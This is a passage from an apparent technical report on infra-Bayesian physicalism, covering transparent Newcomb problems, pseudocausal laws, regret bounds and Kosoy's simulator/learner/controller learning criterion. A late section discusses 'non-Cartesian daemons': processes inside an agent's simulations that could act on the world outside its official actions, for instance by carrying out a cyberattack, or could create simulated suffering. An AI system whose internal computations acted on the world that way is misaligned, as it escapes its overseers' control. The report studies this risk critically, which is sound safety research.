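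This law is pseudocausal. Under every policy, the first box is full with probability at least 0.01 and empty with probability at least 0.01, so neither situation the agent responds to has probability zero. With a perfect predictor, the law would not be pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes would always find the first one empty. An agent that takes both only when the first is empty has a policy consistent with that same destiny, but under the law it would always find the first box full.

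An agent that always takes both boxes gains 100 with probability 0.01 and 10 with probability 0.99, so its Cartesian loss is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. An agent that takes one box when the first is full and both when it is empty has a Cartesian loss of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

The physicalist losses depend on when the universe runs the agent's program on the observation of a full box. If the agent always takes both boxes, the first box is empty with probability 0.99. In some of those cases, α may also contain the policy that takes only one box when the first is full. The substitution test moves the weight of these cases to that policy, which finds an empty box with probability only 0.01. So α can contain that policy in cases with a total probability of at most 0.01, out of the 0.99.

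For the remaining 0.98, every policy in α takes both boxes on seeing the first one full. The universe therefore runs the agent's program on "full" even though the box is empty. This run is the predictor's simulation, which the bridge transform finds without any description of how the predictor works. The simulated copy sees a full box, takes both and has a loss of 0. Since the copy with the lowest loss determines the physicalised loss, the 0.98 adds nothing. The case of a full box also adds nothing, because the loss there is already 0. That leaves 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, from the part where α can contain both policies.

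The agent that takes one box when the first is full gets no such benefit. When the box is full, nothing depends on how the agent would have reacted to an empty one. When the box is empty, the weight of 0.01 fits within the 0.99 that the always-both policy would have. In both cases the agent has only its real experience, so its loss is still 0.108.

The same method gives the losses of all four policies:

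| If the first box is full | If it is empty | Cartesian loss | Physicalist loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both | Takes both | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| Takes one | Takes both | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Takes one | Takes one | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Takes both | Takes one | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The ranking of the two agents reverses here. The Cartesian agent takes one box when the first is full and gains 89.2 on average. The physicalist agent always takes both and actually gains only 10.9, but nearly always some copy of it "gains" 100 inside the predictor. The naive counterfactual gives the same figures, because the fair counterfactual doesn't check the last observation of a history, so the agent is still responsible for its response to both possible observations.

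For a predictor with accuracy p between ½ and 1, the policy of always taking both boxes has a Cartesian loss of 0.9p and a physicalist loss of 0.9(1 − p). Taking one box when the first is full has a loss of 0.9 − 0.8p in both theories. At p = ½ the forecast is no better than chance, the law is causal, and the two theories agree. As p rises, the Cartesian loss of always taking both rises and the physicalist loss falls. The Cartesian agent switches to taking one box once p exceeds 9/17, or about 53%, while the physicalist agent never switches.

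The trouble arises because the first box is transparent. If it were closed until the agent had chosen, the predictor would simulate the same choice the agent really makes, and every destiny would record that choice. The law could then be written in causal form even with a predictor, and Corollary 4.3 would apply.

### A stricter condition that restores the equality

For bounded losses, infra-Bayesian theory also has a stricter definition of pseudocausality. If we delete the destinies that π′ can't produce from any contribution in W(π), the remainder must belong to W(π′), even if its total weight is below 1. The world then can never make things worse for the agent by responding as if it had a different policy, provided that every situation that would reveal the discrepancy counts as a loss of 0.

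Corollary 4.3 therefore holds for every law that meets this stricter condition. The proof uses causality in two places, and both require only that what remains after the deletion is allowed under the new policy. So Kosoy and Appel's remark is right for the wider definition but not for the stricter one.

The transparent box fails the stricter condition. One agent, A, always takes both boxes, and another, B, takes only one when the first is full. If we delete from A's outcomes those that B could not produce, a weight of 0.99 remains on the empty box, but the law assigns that box a weight of only 0.01 for B.

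Adding the missing contributions to the law would let the predictor treat either agent as the other. The two theories would agree again, but the worst-case loss of taking one box when the first is full would rise from 0.108 to 0.891. That equals the loss of always taking both, so neither kind of agent would have a reason to take only one box.

### Two suggested repairs

Kosoy and Appel suggest two ways to extend the translation to some pseudocausal laws, and leave both to future work.

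One idea is that the predictor stops its simulations early. The physicalised loss scores an unfinished life by its worst possible completion, so a copy that is stopped early should rarely be the best-off one and should drop out of the calculation. This doesn't help in the example above. The agent's life ends with its choice, so the simulated copy that takes both boxes has already completed a destiny with a loss of 0.

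Suppose instead that the agent receives its money after choosing, sees the amount and then acts once more. Its loss depends on the amount it sees. The predictor needs only the choice, so nothing depends on what the simulated copy would do afterwards. In the worst completion, the simulated copy sees that it received nothing and has a loss of 1. The real copy with the empty box now has the lower loss, 0.9. The physicalist loss of always taking both boxes returns to 0.891, and the two theories agree.

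There are intermediate cases. Suppose that a share w of the loss is settled by the choice itself and the rest by what comes later. The simulated copy that takes both boxes then has a loss of 1 − w, and the policy of always taking both has a physicalist loss of

0.98 × min(0.9, 1 − w) + 0.009.

For w = 0.5 this is 0.499, much worse than 0.108. The ranking reverses only if w is above about 0.9. So the repair works well here as long as a reasonable share of what the agent cares about comes after the simulation stops. But this depends on the predictor rather than the agent. If the predictor lets its simulated copy see the 100 and records its reaction, the reversal returns.

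The other idea is to give up the purely selfish loss and count only copies in the "baseline reality". Kosoy and Appel don't construct such a loss for this problem, but their Definition 3.2, for losses that depend on unobserved states, offers a natural way to do it. Under that definition, a history counts only if the universe also runs the rule that computes each state of the agent's surroundings from the one before. A predictor that simulates only the agent's choice doesn't compute how a room with a full box would change next, so the simulated history doesn't count and the losses are again 0.891 and 0.108.

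This depends on two conditions. First, the agent must be uncertain about some of the rule's output, because any fact built into its hypothesis counts as realised everywhere, as 2 + 2 = 4 does. The rule meets this condition if it leaves some irrelevant detail open, such as how the coins come to lie on the table.

Second, the predictor must not simulate the room as well. A loss on elΓ depends on which computations the universe runs, not on where it runs them, so a complete simulation counts as much as the original. Such a loss can distinguish the two only if their computations differ. If "baseline reality" means the place where the physics really happens, this theory cannot express it.

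### Dropping the monotonicity principle

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the rule that running more computations can never increase the loss.

It starts from a general description of what an agent can believe about which computations run. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution on Γ×2^Γ that puts weight only on elΓ. If we take any member of the hypothesis, replace the computational universes by others and delete the points whose new universe is outside α, the result must also be a member. For example, an agent that thinks the world may not distinguish between three computational universes must allow each of the three to be the true one.

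The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, always produces a hypothesis of this kind, but only one that also allows the universe to run every program. The conservative bridge transform takes three further steps:

1. From Br(Θ), keep only the contributions that are maximal in the information order. In this order, a contribution moves up if some of its weight moves to a larger α or if it gains weight.
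2. Apply every possible substitution to these contributions, deleting whatever ends up outside α.
3. Add all mixtures and limits, and then all smaller contributions.

For the lamp from the first section that lights one time in three whatever the program outputs, the conservative transform leaves only α = {0, 1}, so the program isn't running. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis. An agent that uses this transform can therefore prefer that a program not run, and act on that preference.

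The conservative transform loses a property called refinement, which the liberal transform has. Under the liberal transform, if an agent narrows its hypothesis, its beliefs about which computations run also narrow or stay the same (Proposition 2.9 of the 2021 article). Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative transform with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one physical state. An agent with no further information concludes that the world doesn't distinguish between the universes, so α = {1, 2}. If the agent becomes certain that 1 is the true universe, the transform gives α = {1}, which the agent had previously excluded.

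Gaining knowledge can therefore raise an agent's expected loss. Suppose the agent has a loss of 1 if the universe distinguishes between 1 and 2, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is 0 before it learns the answer and 1 afterwards, even though its description of the physical world hasn't changed. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel expected that a repair of this kind would somehow damage the ability to learn.

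Ogren raises a related concern about agents that object to certain computations, such as detailed simulations of suffering people. These agents may avoid finding out what those computations output, which could hinder learning. Ogren suggests that the agents might have to be indifferent to whatever runs on one trusted computer.

The translation itself still holds after the change, at least for the physicalised loss. This was deduced in the previous section for Corollary 4.3, where the worst-case contribution is maximal in the information order.

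A similar deduction covers Corollary 4.5. The contribution in which the agent follows π in the worst Turing environment and the universe runs all the other programs has full weight, but it may not be maximal, since some of those programs may not need to run. Because all the sets are finite, some maximal contribution lies at or above it. This maximal contribution can differ only in having larger sets α, and by Proposition 4.4 these still contain exactly the policies in Q₀⁻¹(d). The physicalised loss depends only on those policies, so it stays the same.

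By the same test, the conservative transform does not solve the transparent-box problem. The contribution that gives the always-both policy its loss of 0.009 has full weight, and none of its sets α can grow, so the transform keeps it and the ranking stays reversed. A selfish agent could now use a loss that doesn't depend on the best-off copy, but neither corollary would then apply automatically. Their proofs replace each α with the largest one available, which gives the worst case only if running fewer computations never lowers the loss.

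## What the translation implies for learning, and why physics itself resists it

Corollaries 4.3 and 4.5 each compare losses under a single hypothesis, but a learning agent starts with many hypotheses and doesn't know which one holds. Kosoy and Appel drew no conclusion about learning from these corollaries. The next part derives one from them in a few lines, but the result is not a published theorem.

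### From equal losses to equal regret

Take a class of causal laws W₁, W₂, … with the same actions, observations and time horizon, and translate each W_i into a physicalist hypothesis Θ_i. By Corollary 4.3, every policy π has the same loss under Θ_i as under W_i.

1. The least loss that any policy can achieve is also the same under Θ_i and W_i, because both minima run over the same policies. Subtracting it shows that π has the same regret under both.
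2. Suppose the agent's prior gives Θ_i the weight ζ(i). The policy loss for the whole prior is the weighted average of the losses under each Θ_i, because it makes no difference whether the agent supposes π before or after it mixes its hypotheses.
3. The policy loss is therefore Σ ζ(i) times the loss of π under W_i. A Cartesian agent with the same prior minimises the same sum, so the two agents have the same Bayes-optimal policies.
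4. If the regret of a family of policies vanishes under every W_i, it vanishes under every Θ_i, and the other way round. One class is learnable exactly when the other is.

The second step would fail if the agent rescaled its beliefs, as a Bayesian does. If two hypotheses were equally likely, and one gave the agent a 0.9 probability of taking some action while the other gave it 0.1, conditioning the mixture on that action would raise the first hypothesis's weight to 0.9 merely because the agent considered taking it. Conditioning each hypothesis separately would leave both weights at ½. A translated hypothesis leaves the agent's policy completely open, and nothing is rescaled, so each hypothesis keeps its full prior weight whichever policy the agent considers.

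Learnability concerns infinitely many turns, in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the corollary covers only a finite number of turns N. The turns after N have a total weight of γ^N, so leaving them out changes any regret by at most that much. For γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the change is at most about 0.00004. If N grows fast enough as γ approaches 1, this bound goes to 0. Each law then corresponds to a sequence of physicalist hypotheses, one for each N.

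In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi proves that bandit laws, for example, are learnable with the policy that works for ordinary bandits. This policy plays the best arm so far and occasionally tries the others. Suppose the best arm guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.6. However the world behaves within the law, the average loss on that arm settles at 0.6 or below. Apart from occasional exploration, the policy plays another arm only while that arm has an even lower average, so the policy's overall average can't stay above 0.6. The same policy learns the translated class.

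Rates of learning carry over too. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for episodes with finitely many states and actions holds unchanged for the translated problem. Corollary 4.3 covers only deterministic policies, so a randomized algorithm has to receive its coin tosses as observations. The balls of arms and outcomes in Kosoy and Pathak are infinite sets, and the 2021 translation doesn't cover them.

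For an agent with a computer, the same four steps work with Turing laws and Corollary 4.5.

### Universes that are not translations

Every translated hypothesis describes a universe in which the agent is certain to live one life of full length. Physics gives no such assurance.

The transfer works in both directions, so a Cartesian class with a trap becomes a physicalist class with a trap. Cartesian theorists usually avoid the problem by choosing a class in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For a physicalist agent, this choice amounts to claiming that the universe will keep running the agent's program whatever the agent does, and that every mistake is reversible. An agent that can destroy its own hardware knows this is false. Kosoy has concluded that learning hypotheses about the physical universe is impossible in general, and the later criterion with three modules requires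 learning about mathematics instead.

A different problem arises when the universe may not contain the agent, because low regret is then too easy to achieve. In the lamp example, the two actions differed in loss by t, where 1 − t was the largest probability that the universe didn't run the agent. If t is 0.01, an agent that takes the wrong action has a regret of only 0.01.

Short lives have the same effect. Suppose the universe stops running the agent after ten turns, whatever the agent does. The physicalised loss treats the missing turns as the worst possible ones, so two policies can differ only over the first ten turns, which have a total weight of 1 − γ¹⁰. As γ approaches 1, this weight goes to zero, and so does the regret of every policy, including those that ignore all evidence. A definition of learning for physicalist agents therefore has to be based on how well the agent does given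 that it exists.

When a universe contains several copies of an agent, regret can vanish, even over a long life, without any copy learning anything. In this invented example, an agent sees the number 1 or 2, chooses x or y, and then either sees a prize or doesn't. Its loss is 0 with the prize and 1 without. In one universe x wins the prize, and in the other y does. Both universes contain two copies of the agent, one that sees 1 and one that sees 2, so a copy can't use its number to work out which universe it is in. Under the policy "x after 1, y after 2", one copy wins in each universe. The best-off copy determines the physicalised loss, so the policy has zero loss and zero regret in both universes. A single agent that saw a random number and followed the same policy would lose half the time.

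### When an experiment is cheap

In 2022, Kosoy suggested to Filan that an agent that can experiment without loss should do as well as if it already knew its universe. The suggestion also covers experiments that involve a small loss and experiments that only narrow down which universe the agent is in to a group of possibilities.

The argument is short. Let V_i be the least loss that any policy achieves under Θ_i. Let e be the policy of running the experiment, reading off the hypothesis and then following the best policy for it. Say that the experiment costs c if the loss of e under each Θ_i is at most V_i + c. Then

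min over π of Σ ζ(i) L_pol(π; Θ_i) ≤ Σ ζ(i) L_pol(e; Θ_i) ≤ Σ ζ(i) V_i + c.

The first inequality holds because a Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as e on average, and the second is the assumption about the cost.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, each with its own matching action, and the loss is 0 for the action that matches the true hypothesis and 1 for the other. An agent that has to guess has an expected loss of 0.5. If it can first run an experiment that reveals the true hypothesis but adds 0.01 to the loss, its expected loss falls to 0.01. If the experiment gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.06.

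The bound is an average over the prior, and a Bayes-optimal agent needn't run the experiment:

| Prior weight of the less likely hypothesis | Expected loss of the better guess | Expected loss with the experiment | Regret of the Bayes-optimal policy if the less likely hypothesis holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the last row, the experiment would add more loss than it is expected to prevent, so the agent guesses, and its guess is completely wrong in the unlikely universe. This problem disappears as the agent's lifetime grows (γ → 1). If each turn's loss is at most 1, an experiment that takes k turns and has no lasting effects adds a loss c of at most 1 − γᵏ. For any fixed prior ζ, c eventually becomes small enough that experimenting is worthwhile. The Bayes-optimal regret under Θ_i is at most c/ζ(i), so it tends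 to 0 and the class is learnable.

The only difficult assumption is that e loses at most V_i + c. It fails if the experiment is itself a trap. Under the naive counterfactual, it can also fail even when the experiment itself causes no loss, because the agent's loss then also depends on what its program does when given forged memories of other results.

The example with two flashes of light shows the size of the failure. The flashes add no loss, so c = 0. With equal prior weights, the bound on average loss would be 0 under the naive counterfactual, but every policy has an average loss of ½. Under the fair counterfactual, the bound is ½, and going left after two red flashes achieves it.

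Since the fair counterfactual doesn't check a history's last observation, the experiment has to show its result at least twice, with an action in between. For γ = 0.99, the loss from a two-turn experiment of this kind is at most about 0.02. This precaution fails if a simulator runs the program on every step of the false record. The simulation then counts as a real copy of the agent under the definition, and the experiment no longer reveals which universe the agent is in.

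The inequality above assumes the cost c instead of deriving it from a physical description of the experiment, so it is not yet the kind of regret bound that Kosoy and Appel wanted.

### Running a program as an experiment

The computational version, which Kosoy also described to Filan, replaces the experiment with a program. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a program outputs 0 or 1. It considers both equally likely, and its loss is 0 if it wins and 1 if it doesn't. Running the program first adds a loss of 0.01 but reduces the total expected loss from 0.5 to 0.01, as before. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, either bet has a worst-case loss of 1, and running the program still reduces it to 0.01.

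This version is better supported because its bound follows from a published result. For a Turing law, a Cartesian agent that runs the program has a loss at most c higher than if it already knew the output. By Corollary 4.5, the physicalist agent has the same loss.

It inherits that result's assumptions. The computer must be reliable, the program's output can't depend on the agent's policy, and the agent's loss can't depend on whether the program runs. The program must also finish in time, so a hypothesis that bounds its running time is more useful to a learner than one that only predicts its output.

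Mathematics is safer to experiment on than physical objects, because a careless test can destroy an object but no test changes what a program outputs. The only traps are in the physics around the computer, such as an overheating processor or a deadline that passes while the agent is calculating.

### Programs that leave no trace

It is easier to get evidence that the universe runs a program than evidence that it doesn't. Take a program that finds the prime factors of a very large number. If a screen displays the factors, an agent can check them by multiplying, and correct factors are hard to explain unless something computed them. But seeing a thousand blank screens doesn't establish that nothing computes the factors.

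The original bridge transform has this asymmetry built in, and the conservative one removes it, but Kosoy holds that the limit on learning remains. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, which restricts the guarantees a learning theory can offer under each hypothesis separately.

Kosoy gave no proof, but an invented example supports the claim. Each turn has its own program, and the agent loses 1 on every turn whose program the universe runs. Nothing runs these programs in one universe, while in the other a hidden machine runs them all, except on turns when the agent accepts a loss of 0.2 to use a shield. The agent cannot observe any effect of the machine or the shield.

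| Policy | Average regret if there is no machine | Average regret if there is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the shield | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always uses the shield | 0.2 | 0 |
| Uses the shield on 80% of turns | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The agent's observations are the same in both universes, so it uses the shield equally often in both. No policy can bring the regret below 0.16 in both, however long the agent lives. The agent fails to learn because its losses don't affect its observations. This happens even though there is no trap, since the agent can choose differently on every turn.

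A hidden machine would also confuse an agent that wanted the programs to run, but that agent could make sure they run by using a computer it can see. An agent that wants them not to run has no similar way to make sure they don't.

A prior can still make the agent confident. If the prior gives the hidden machine a weight of 0.001, never using the shield has an average regret of only 0.0008 over the prior. But that confidence comes entirely from the prior, and no observation will correct it if it is wrong.

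### Which bounds exist

The 2021 article contains no regret bound. Kosoy and Appel listed such bounds as future work and gave the cheap experiment as an example. About a year later, Kosoy reported having worked mainly on bandits in the meantime. There had been little progress on the open physicalist problems, but no new flaws had been found.

In April 2025, Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* described the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism, now that monotonicity was no longer an obstacle. Nobody appears to have published a regret bound for general physicalist hypotheses since then, under either that name or the newer one, formal computational realism. The regret bounds from 2024 to 2026 all concern Cartesian agents.

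Physicalist regret bounds don't seem to be anyone's top priority. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's proposal to hire a third researcher, lists three main areas of work: learning that exploits how regularities are built from simpler ones, agents that reason about their own thinking, and groups of agents. Physicalist regret bounds aren't among them, although the second area is meant to help agents deal with traps.

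The deduction at the start of this section gives physicalist regret bounds for translated causal and Turing laws, but only in universes that a Cartesian agent could already learn. For universes that may not contain the agent, or that contain several copies of it, there is so far only the sketch of the low-loss experiment.

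## A criterion for learning mathematics: simulator, learner and controller

Because of traps, no agent can be sure of learning which physical universe it is in. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a page of running notes, proposes a definition of learning that accepts this limit. The agent has to learn only about computable mathematics, that is, what programs output, and it can test this by running them. Its beliefs about physics are a fixed prior, and training doesn't have to improve them.

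The proposal is a long comment with definitions and remarks but no proofs. It was written by 12 December 2025, when Kosoy referred to it in another comment, and is probably older, since it still calls the theory infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy considers it a candidate for the ultimate standard of how an agent should behave. The definitions below are Kosoy's, but the examples were invented for this report, and the calculations with them are deduced from the definitions.

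### Planning as a mathematical problem

Kosoy states that an agent that learns mathematics in this sense will approximate Bayesian planning under its physical prior. This is because once the prior is fixed, the expected loss of any plan is a mathematical quantity, which a program can compute or estimate.

Suppose a robot has to cross a river by one of two bridges, one of which is rotten. The robot's prior assigns probability 0.9 to the right-hand bridge being rotten. Falling into the river has a loss of 1. The robot can tap the bridges first, which adds a loss of 0.01 and always reveals the rotten one.

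| Program for the robot | Expected loss under the prior |
|---|---|
| Cross on the right | 0.9 |
| Cross on the left | 0.1 |
| Tap, then cross by the sound bridge | 0.01 |

The robot can estimate these numbers before it reaches the river by simulating each program in universes drawn from the prior. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.005.

The best program still learns something about physics, since it reacts to what the tapping reveals. But it taps only because the prior makes tapping worthwhile, and the robot isn't guaranteed to do well in the universe it is really in. If the robot couldn't tap, it would cross on the left, and if the left bridge were the rotten one, it would fall in no matter how long it had trained.

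### Three modules and two phases

Kosoy divides the agent into modules that separate mathematical experiments from dealings with the outside world:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Commands to start or stop computations (alphabet I_S) | Reports of the results (O_S) |
| Learner | The Simulator's reports | Commands to the Simulator, and a program for the Controller (I_C) |
| Controller | The finished program, then observations from outside (O) | Actions (A) |

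The Simulator and the Controller are universal computers. The Learner is the machine-learning part, and the definition is meant to evaluate the Learner's algorithm.

During the training phase, which lasts τ steps, the Learner exchanges messages with the Simulator and receives no observations from outside. At each step it sends one command and one symbol of the Controller's program, so the finished program g has τ symbols. In the deployment phase, the Controller runs g and handles all actions and observations. In the bridge example, the Learner would have the Simulator run the three programs and would then send the third one to the Controller.

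Kosoy calls τ "computational time", but it can stand for any measure of the computing resources available in training. The Controller's resources may grow with τ. The definition assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that any given computation that halts runs fast once τ is large enough. Kosoy doesn't state these assumptions formally.

All three modules are programs, so their behaviour depends on the computational universe y:

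- D_L(y, τ, h) is the probability distribution from which the Learner draws its next command and symbol after an exchange h with the Simulator.
- D_S(y, c) is the Simulator's report after a sequence of commands c.
- D_C(y, g, o) is the Controller's action after observations o, if it is running g.

The Learner obtains its own source code by quining. The connected modules form a single program, D_S ⊗ D_L ⊗ D_C, which takes a training time and a history of outside actions and observations, and returns a distribution over the next action.

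### Beliefs about mathematics and physics

The agent has a class ℋ of mathematical hypotheses. Each hypothesis Θ in ℋ is an ultradistribution on Γ, the set of computational universes. One hypothesis might be that the digits of √2 behave like fair coin tosses.

The physical prior ξ assigns to every y an ultradistribution ξ(y) over sets α of computational universes. It describes which computations the universe would run if the programs had the outputs in y. (This ξ is unrelated to the baseline ξ in the definition of physicalist intelligence.) This version omits the physical states of Kosoy and Appel's original theory. The combined hypothesis is Θ ⋉ ξ, where Θ determines the beliefs about y and ξ(y) determines the beliefs about α. Every hypothesis in ℋ uses the same ξ.

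The two parts have to satisfy three coherence conditions:

1. If ξ(y) gives positive weight to α, then y ∈ α.
2. For all y and y′ and every θ in ξ(y), the contribution χ_{y′∈α} θ belongs to ξ(y′).
3. For every Θ in ℋ, every θ in Θ, every function s from Γ to Γ, and every way φ of choosing a member φ(y) of each ξ(y), pr χ (s×id)₊(θ ⋉ φ) belongs to Θ.

The first condition is familiar: the physical world can't exclude the outputs that programs really have.

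In the second, χ deletes the weight on sets α that don't contain y′. If the physical world doesn't distinguish y from y′, the prior must allow that world under both. Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the prior has the universe ignore the program if the output is 0 and run it if the output is 1. This is incoherent because a universe that ignores the program can't depend on its output, so the prior must also allow the universe to ignore the program when the output is 1.

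The third condition applies the substitution test from the bridge transform to mathematical beliefs. If the universe certainly doesn't run the program, Θ can't make it certain that the output is 0, because replacing 0 with 1 gives certainty that the output is 1, and Θ would have to allow that too. If the universe certainly runs the program, the replacement falls outside α and χ removes it, so the condition doesn't limit how certain the output can be under Θ.

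Adding possibilities can always make incoherent beliefs coherent. Any prior that meets the first condition has a unique smallest extension that also meets the second. Given such a prior, any mathematical belief has a unique smallest extension that meets the third.

Kosoy also sketches how a prior over physics could favour simple theories, as Solomonoff's prior does. Each theory is a machine that decides whether some y′ belongs to α when the true computational universe is y. The machine can query the output of any program under y and under y′, and it has one source of random bits and another of bits with Knightian uncertainty. It may exclude y′ only if at least one program it queried has different outputs under y and y′. The first coherence condition then holds automatically, because the machine can never exclude y itself.

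### A gap in the coherence conditions

Kosoy says that the three conditions together make Θ ⋉ ξ a coherent hypothesis of the physicalist theory. This is true in the simple cases above, where the universe certainly runs the program or certainly does not run it, but it appears to fail when neither is certain.

Suppose that, whatever the output, the universe runs the program with probability 0.7 and ignores it with probability 0.3. Let Θ be the smallest belief that contains certainty of output 0 and meets the third condition. Replacing 0 by 1 leaves a weight of 0.3, so Θ allows output 1 with a weight of at most 0.3. In the combined hypothesis, "the output is 1 and the universe ignores the program" has a weight of at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But starting from certainty of output 0 in the combined hypothesis and making the same replacement gives this case a weight of 0.3, so the combined hypothesis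 fails the substitution test.

Applying the test to Θ ⋉ ξ itself would close the gap, but in this example only complete ignorance about the output would pass, even if the chance that the universe ignores the program were one in a million. A better joint hypothesis exists, but it doesn't factor into a belief about mathematics and this physical prior. Kosoy lists the assumption that every hypothesis factors in this way among the open questions, and this example is a reason to relax it.

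### Training time and metapolicies

After each exchange with the Simulator, the Learner's policy gives a probability distribution over the next command and the next symbol of the Controller's program. The probabilities must be rational numbers so that a program can compute them exactly. Randomness matters for the regret bound because it prevents the worst case from changing exactly at the points the Learner chooses to sample.

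A metapolicy μ gives a policy μ(τ) for every training time τ. A Learner with ten steps should probably send the first reasonable program it finds, while one with ten million can test many programs before it commits to one. The metapolicy plays the same role as the family of policies, one for each discount factor, in the Cartesian definition of learnability.

The definition evaluates a metapolicy μ at training time τ by comparing μ(τ) with other policies π that the Learner could have followed. The combined rule μπ follows μ at all training times below τ and π at τ.

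### Consistent counterpossibles

As with the fair counterfactual, Kosoy needs to say what it means to suppose that the agent follows a policy. The supposition selects a set of computational universes, which Kosoy calls counterpossibles because most of them contain outputs that the programs could not really have. For a rule ν such as μπ, a computational universe y is consistent with ν up to τ if

1. for every k < τ and every exchange h of fewer than k steps, D_L(y, k, h) = ν(k, h), and
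2. for every k ≤ τ and every outside history h, (D_S ⊗ D_L ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h) = (D_S ⊗ ν ⊗ D_C)(y, k, h).

The first condition requires the Learner's program to match the metapolicy in every response at shorter training times, the "computational past". The second condition compares only the outward behaviour of the three modules together. For k < τ it follows from the first, so it adds a constraint only at τ.

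For example, suppose both μ(2) and π have the Learner simulate P and then send a program that goes left. The training time is 3, and the Learner matches μ for k = 1.

| Learner with 2 steps | Learner with 3 steps | Consistent with μπ? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates P, sends "left" | Simulates P, sends "left" | Yes |
| Simulates P, sends "left" | Simulates Q, sends "left" | Yes |
| Simulates P, sends "left" | Simulates P, sends "right" | No |
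| Simulates Q, sends "left" | Simulates P, sends "left" | No |

In the second row, the Learner differs from π only in what it simulates. The agent still goes left, so the supposition allows this Learner. It would also allow a Learner that sent a differently written program with the same behaviour.

Kosoy applies the stricter test in the computational past because it supplies valid information without interfering with learning or the choice of policy. All the policies compared at τ share the same past, so the first condition excludes the same computational universes for each.

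### Why the modules are judged together

Kosoy could have applied the stricter test at τ as well, and gives three reasons for testing only the combined behaviour there.

The agent should ignore the side effects of running simulations. These include physical effects, such as heat from the processor, and any direct effect on the loss, as when an agent that cares about suffering simulates someone who suffers. Learning requires unlimited experiments, and an agent that had to count the side effects of each one usually couldn't run enough of them.

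The Learner also has to be able to trust the Simulator. Suppose someone runs a separate copy of the Learner and gives it a false report that 91 is prime. The second condition doesn't constrain this copy, because it covers only how the Learner responds to reports that the Simulator would really give in y. The agent therefore doesn't have to plan for false reports, much as it didn't have to account for forged memories under the earlier fair counterfactual.

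The third reason is that the agent should be able to trust the Controller. A symbol in the Controller's program is connected to a motor or a camera only because the Controller runs that program. Kosoy notes that learning itself doesn't require this trust, but without it the agent's actions and observations would lose their meaning.

The new supposition gives no similar protection against forged observations from outside, because the second condition covers every outside history, whether or not the agent lived through it. In the earlier two-flash example, suppose the prior gives the world with the forged memory a probability of 0.8. After two red flashes, going right then has an average loss of 0.2 and going left has 0.8, so the new agent goes right. The definition doesn't require low regret in each physical world separately, so the agent can keep the gain that the fair agent gave up.

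### Harm caused by the agent's own computations

"Ignoring" side effects here means that they don't change which program the agent prefers. Suppose that one program for the Controller has a loss of 0.1 and another 0.3, and that running a certain simulation adds 0.5. If the agent is completely uncertain about what its Learner does, then in the worst case the Learner runs that simulation whichever program the agent sends. The losses become 0.6 and 0.8, which still differ by 0.2, so the agent's preference doesn't change. This fails if the simulation alone is enough to bring the loss to 1. Losses can't exceed 1, so both programs would then have a loss of 1 and the agent would have no preference between them.

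The Learner is also free to run the simulation in reality, since doing so never counts against it. Kosoy raises the danger that the ignored side effects could produce "non-Cartesian daemons", which are roughly harmful processes that arise within the agent's computations and affect the world without going through its official actions. Kosoy offers three replies:

- During training the algorithm has no access to outside observations, so nothing inside it is likely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack.
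- During deployment, any danger would come from the algorithm that the Controller runs, and the loss does take that algorithm into account.
- The agent might be able to modify itself to become safer, and its designers could deliberately include the means to do so among its actions. This would probably require a carefully designed prior.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the Learner mainly simulates the physical prior. A detailed prior contains a lot of information about computers and networks, and a process inside the simulation could use it without making any observations. The second reply is sound, but it doesn't apply to training. The third comes too late for anything that happens in training, because the agent can't take any outside action until the Controller starts running.

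None of the replies addresses simulated suffering, which would be bad even if nothing escaped from the computer. The definition in effect makes the agent indifferent to whatever runs on one trusted computer, as Ogren suggested. This makes learning possible, but an agent that cares about simulated people would have to stop caring about the ones it simulates itself. Protecting them would require restricting what the Simulator can run, but the definition assumes that it can run anything.

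### Choosing a policy in advance

Priorism is Kosoy's term for the updateless approach of choosing a whole policy by the prior. Kosoy concedes that the new definition departs from priorism by ignoring side effects and treating randomness differently.

Kosoy's defence borrows a principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky was answering the objection that a powerful being could make any theory of rationality look bad by rewarding irrational agents. He replied that a decision problem is fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy argues that, by the same principle, we shouldn't judge an agent by its internal thought process.

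This principle works well against contrived problems, such as a being that punishes anyone who does long division, but it is less convincing for ordinary side effects. If the data centre running an agent uses up a town's water, it does so whatever the agent decides, and the harm remains even if we call the problem unfair. The principle explains why a theory of decisions may leave out such side effects, but it doesn't show that an agent's designers can ignore them.

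A second conflict with priorism concerns learning. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates it with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. The predictor could also return every week and always use the same toss. If that toss landed tails, the updateless agent pays $100 a week forever, for the sake of a heads outcome that it has long known did not happen.

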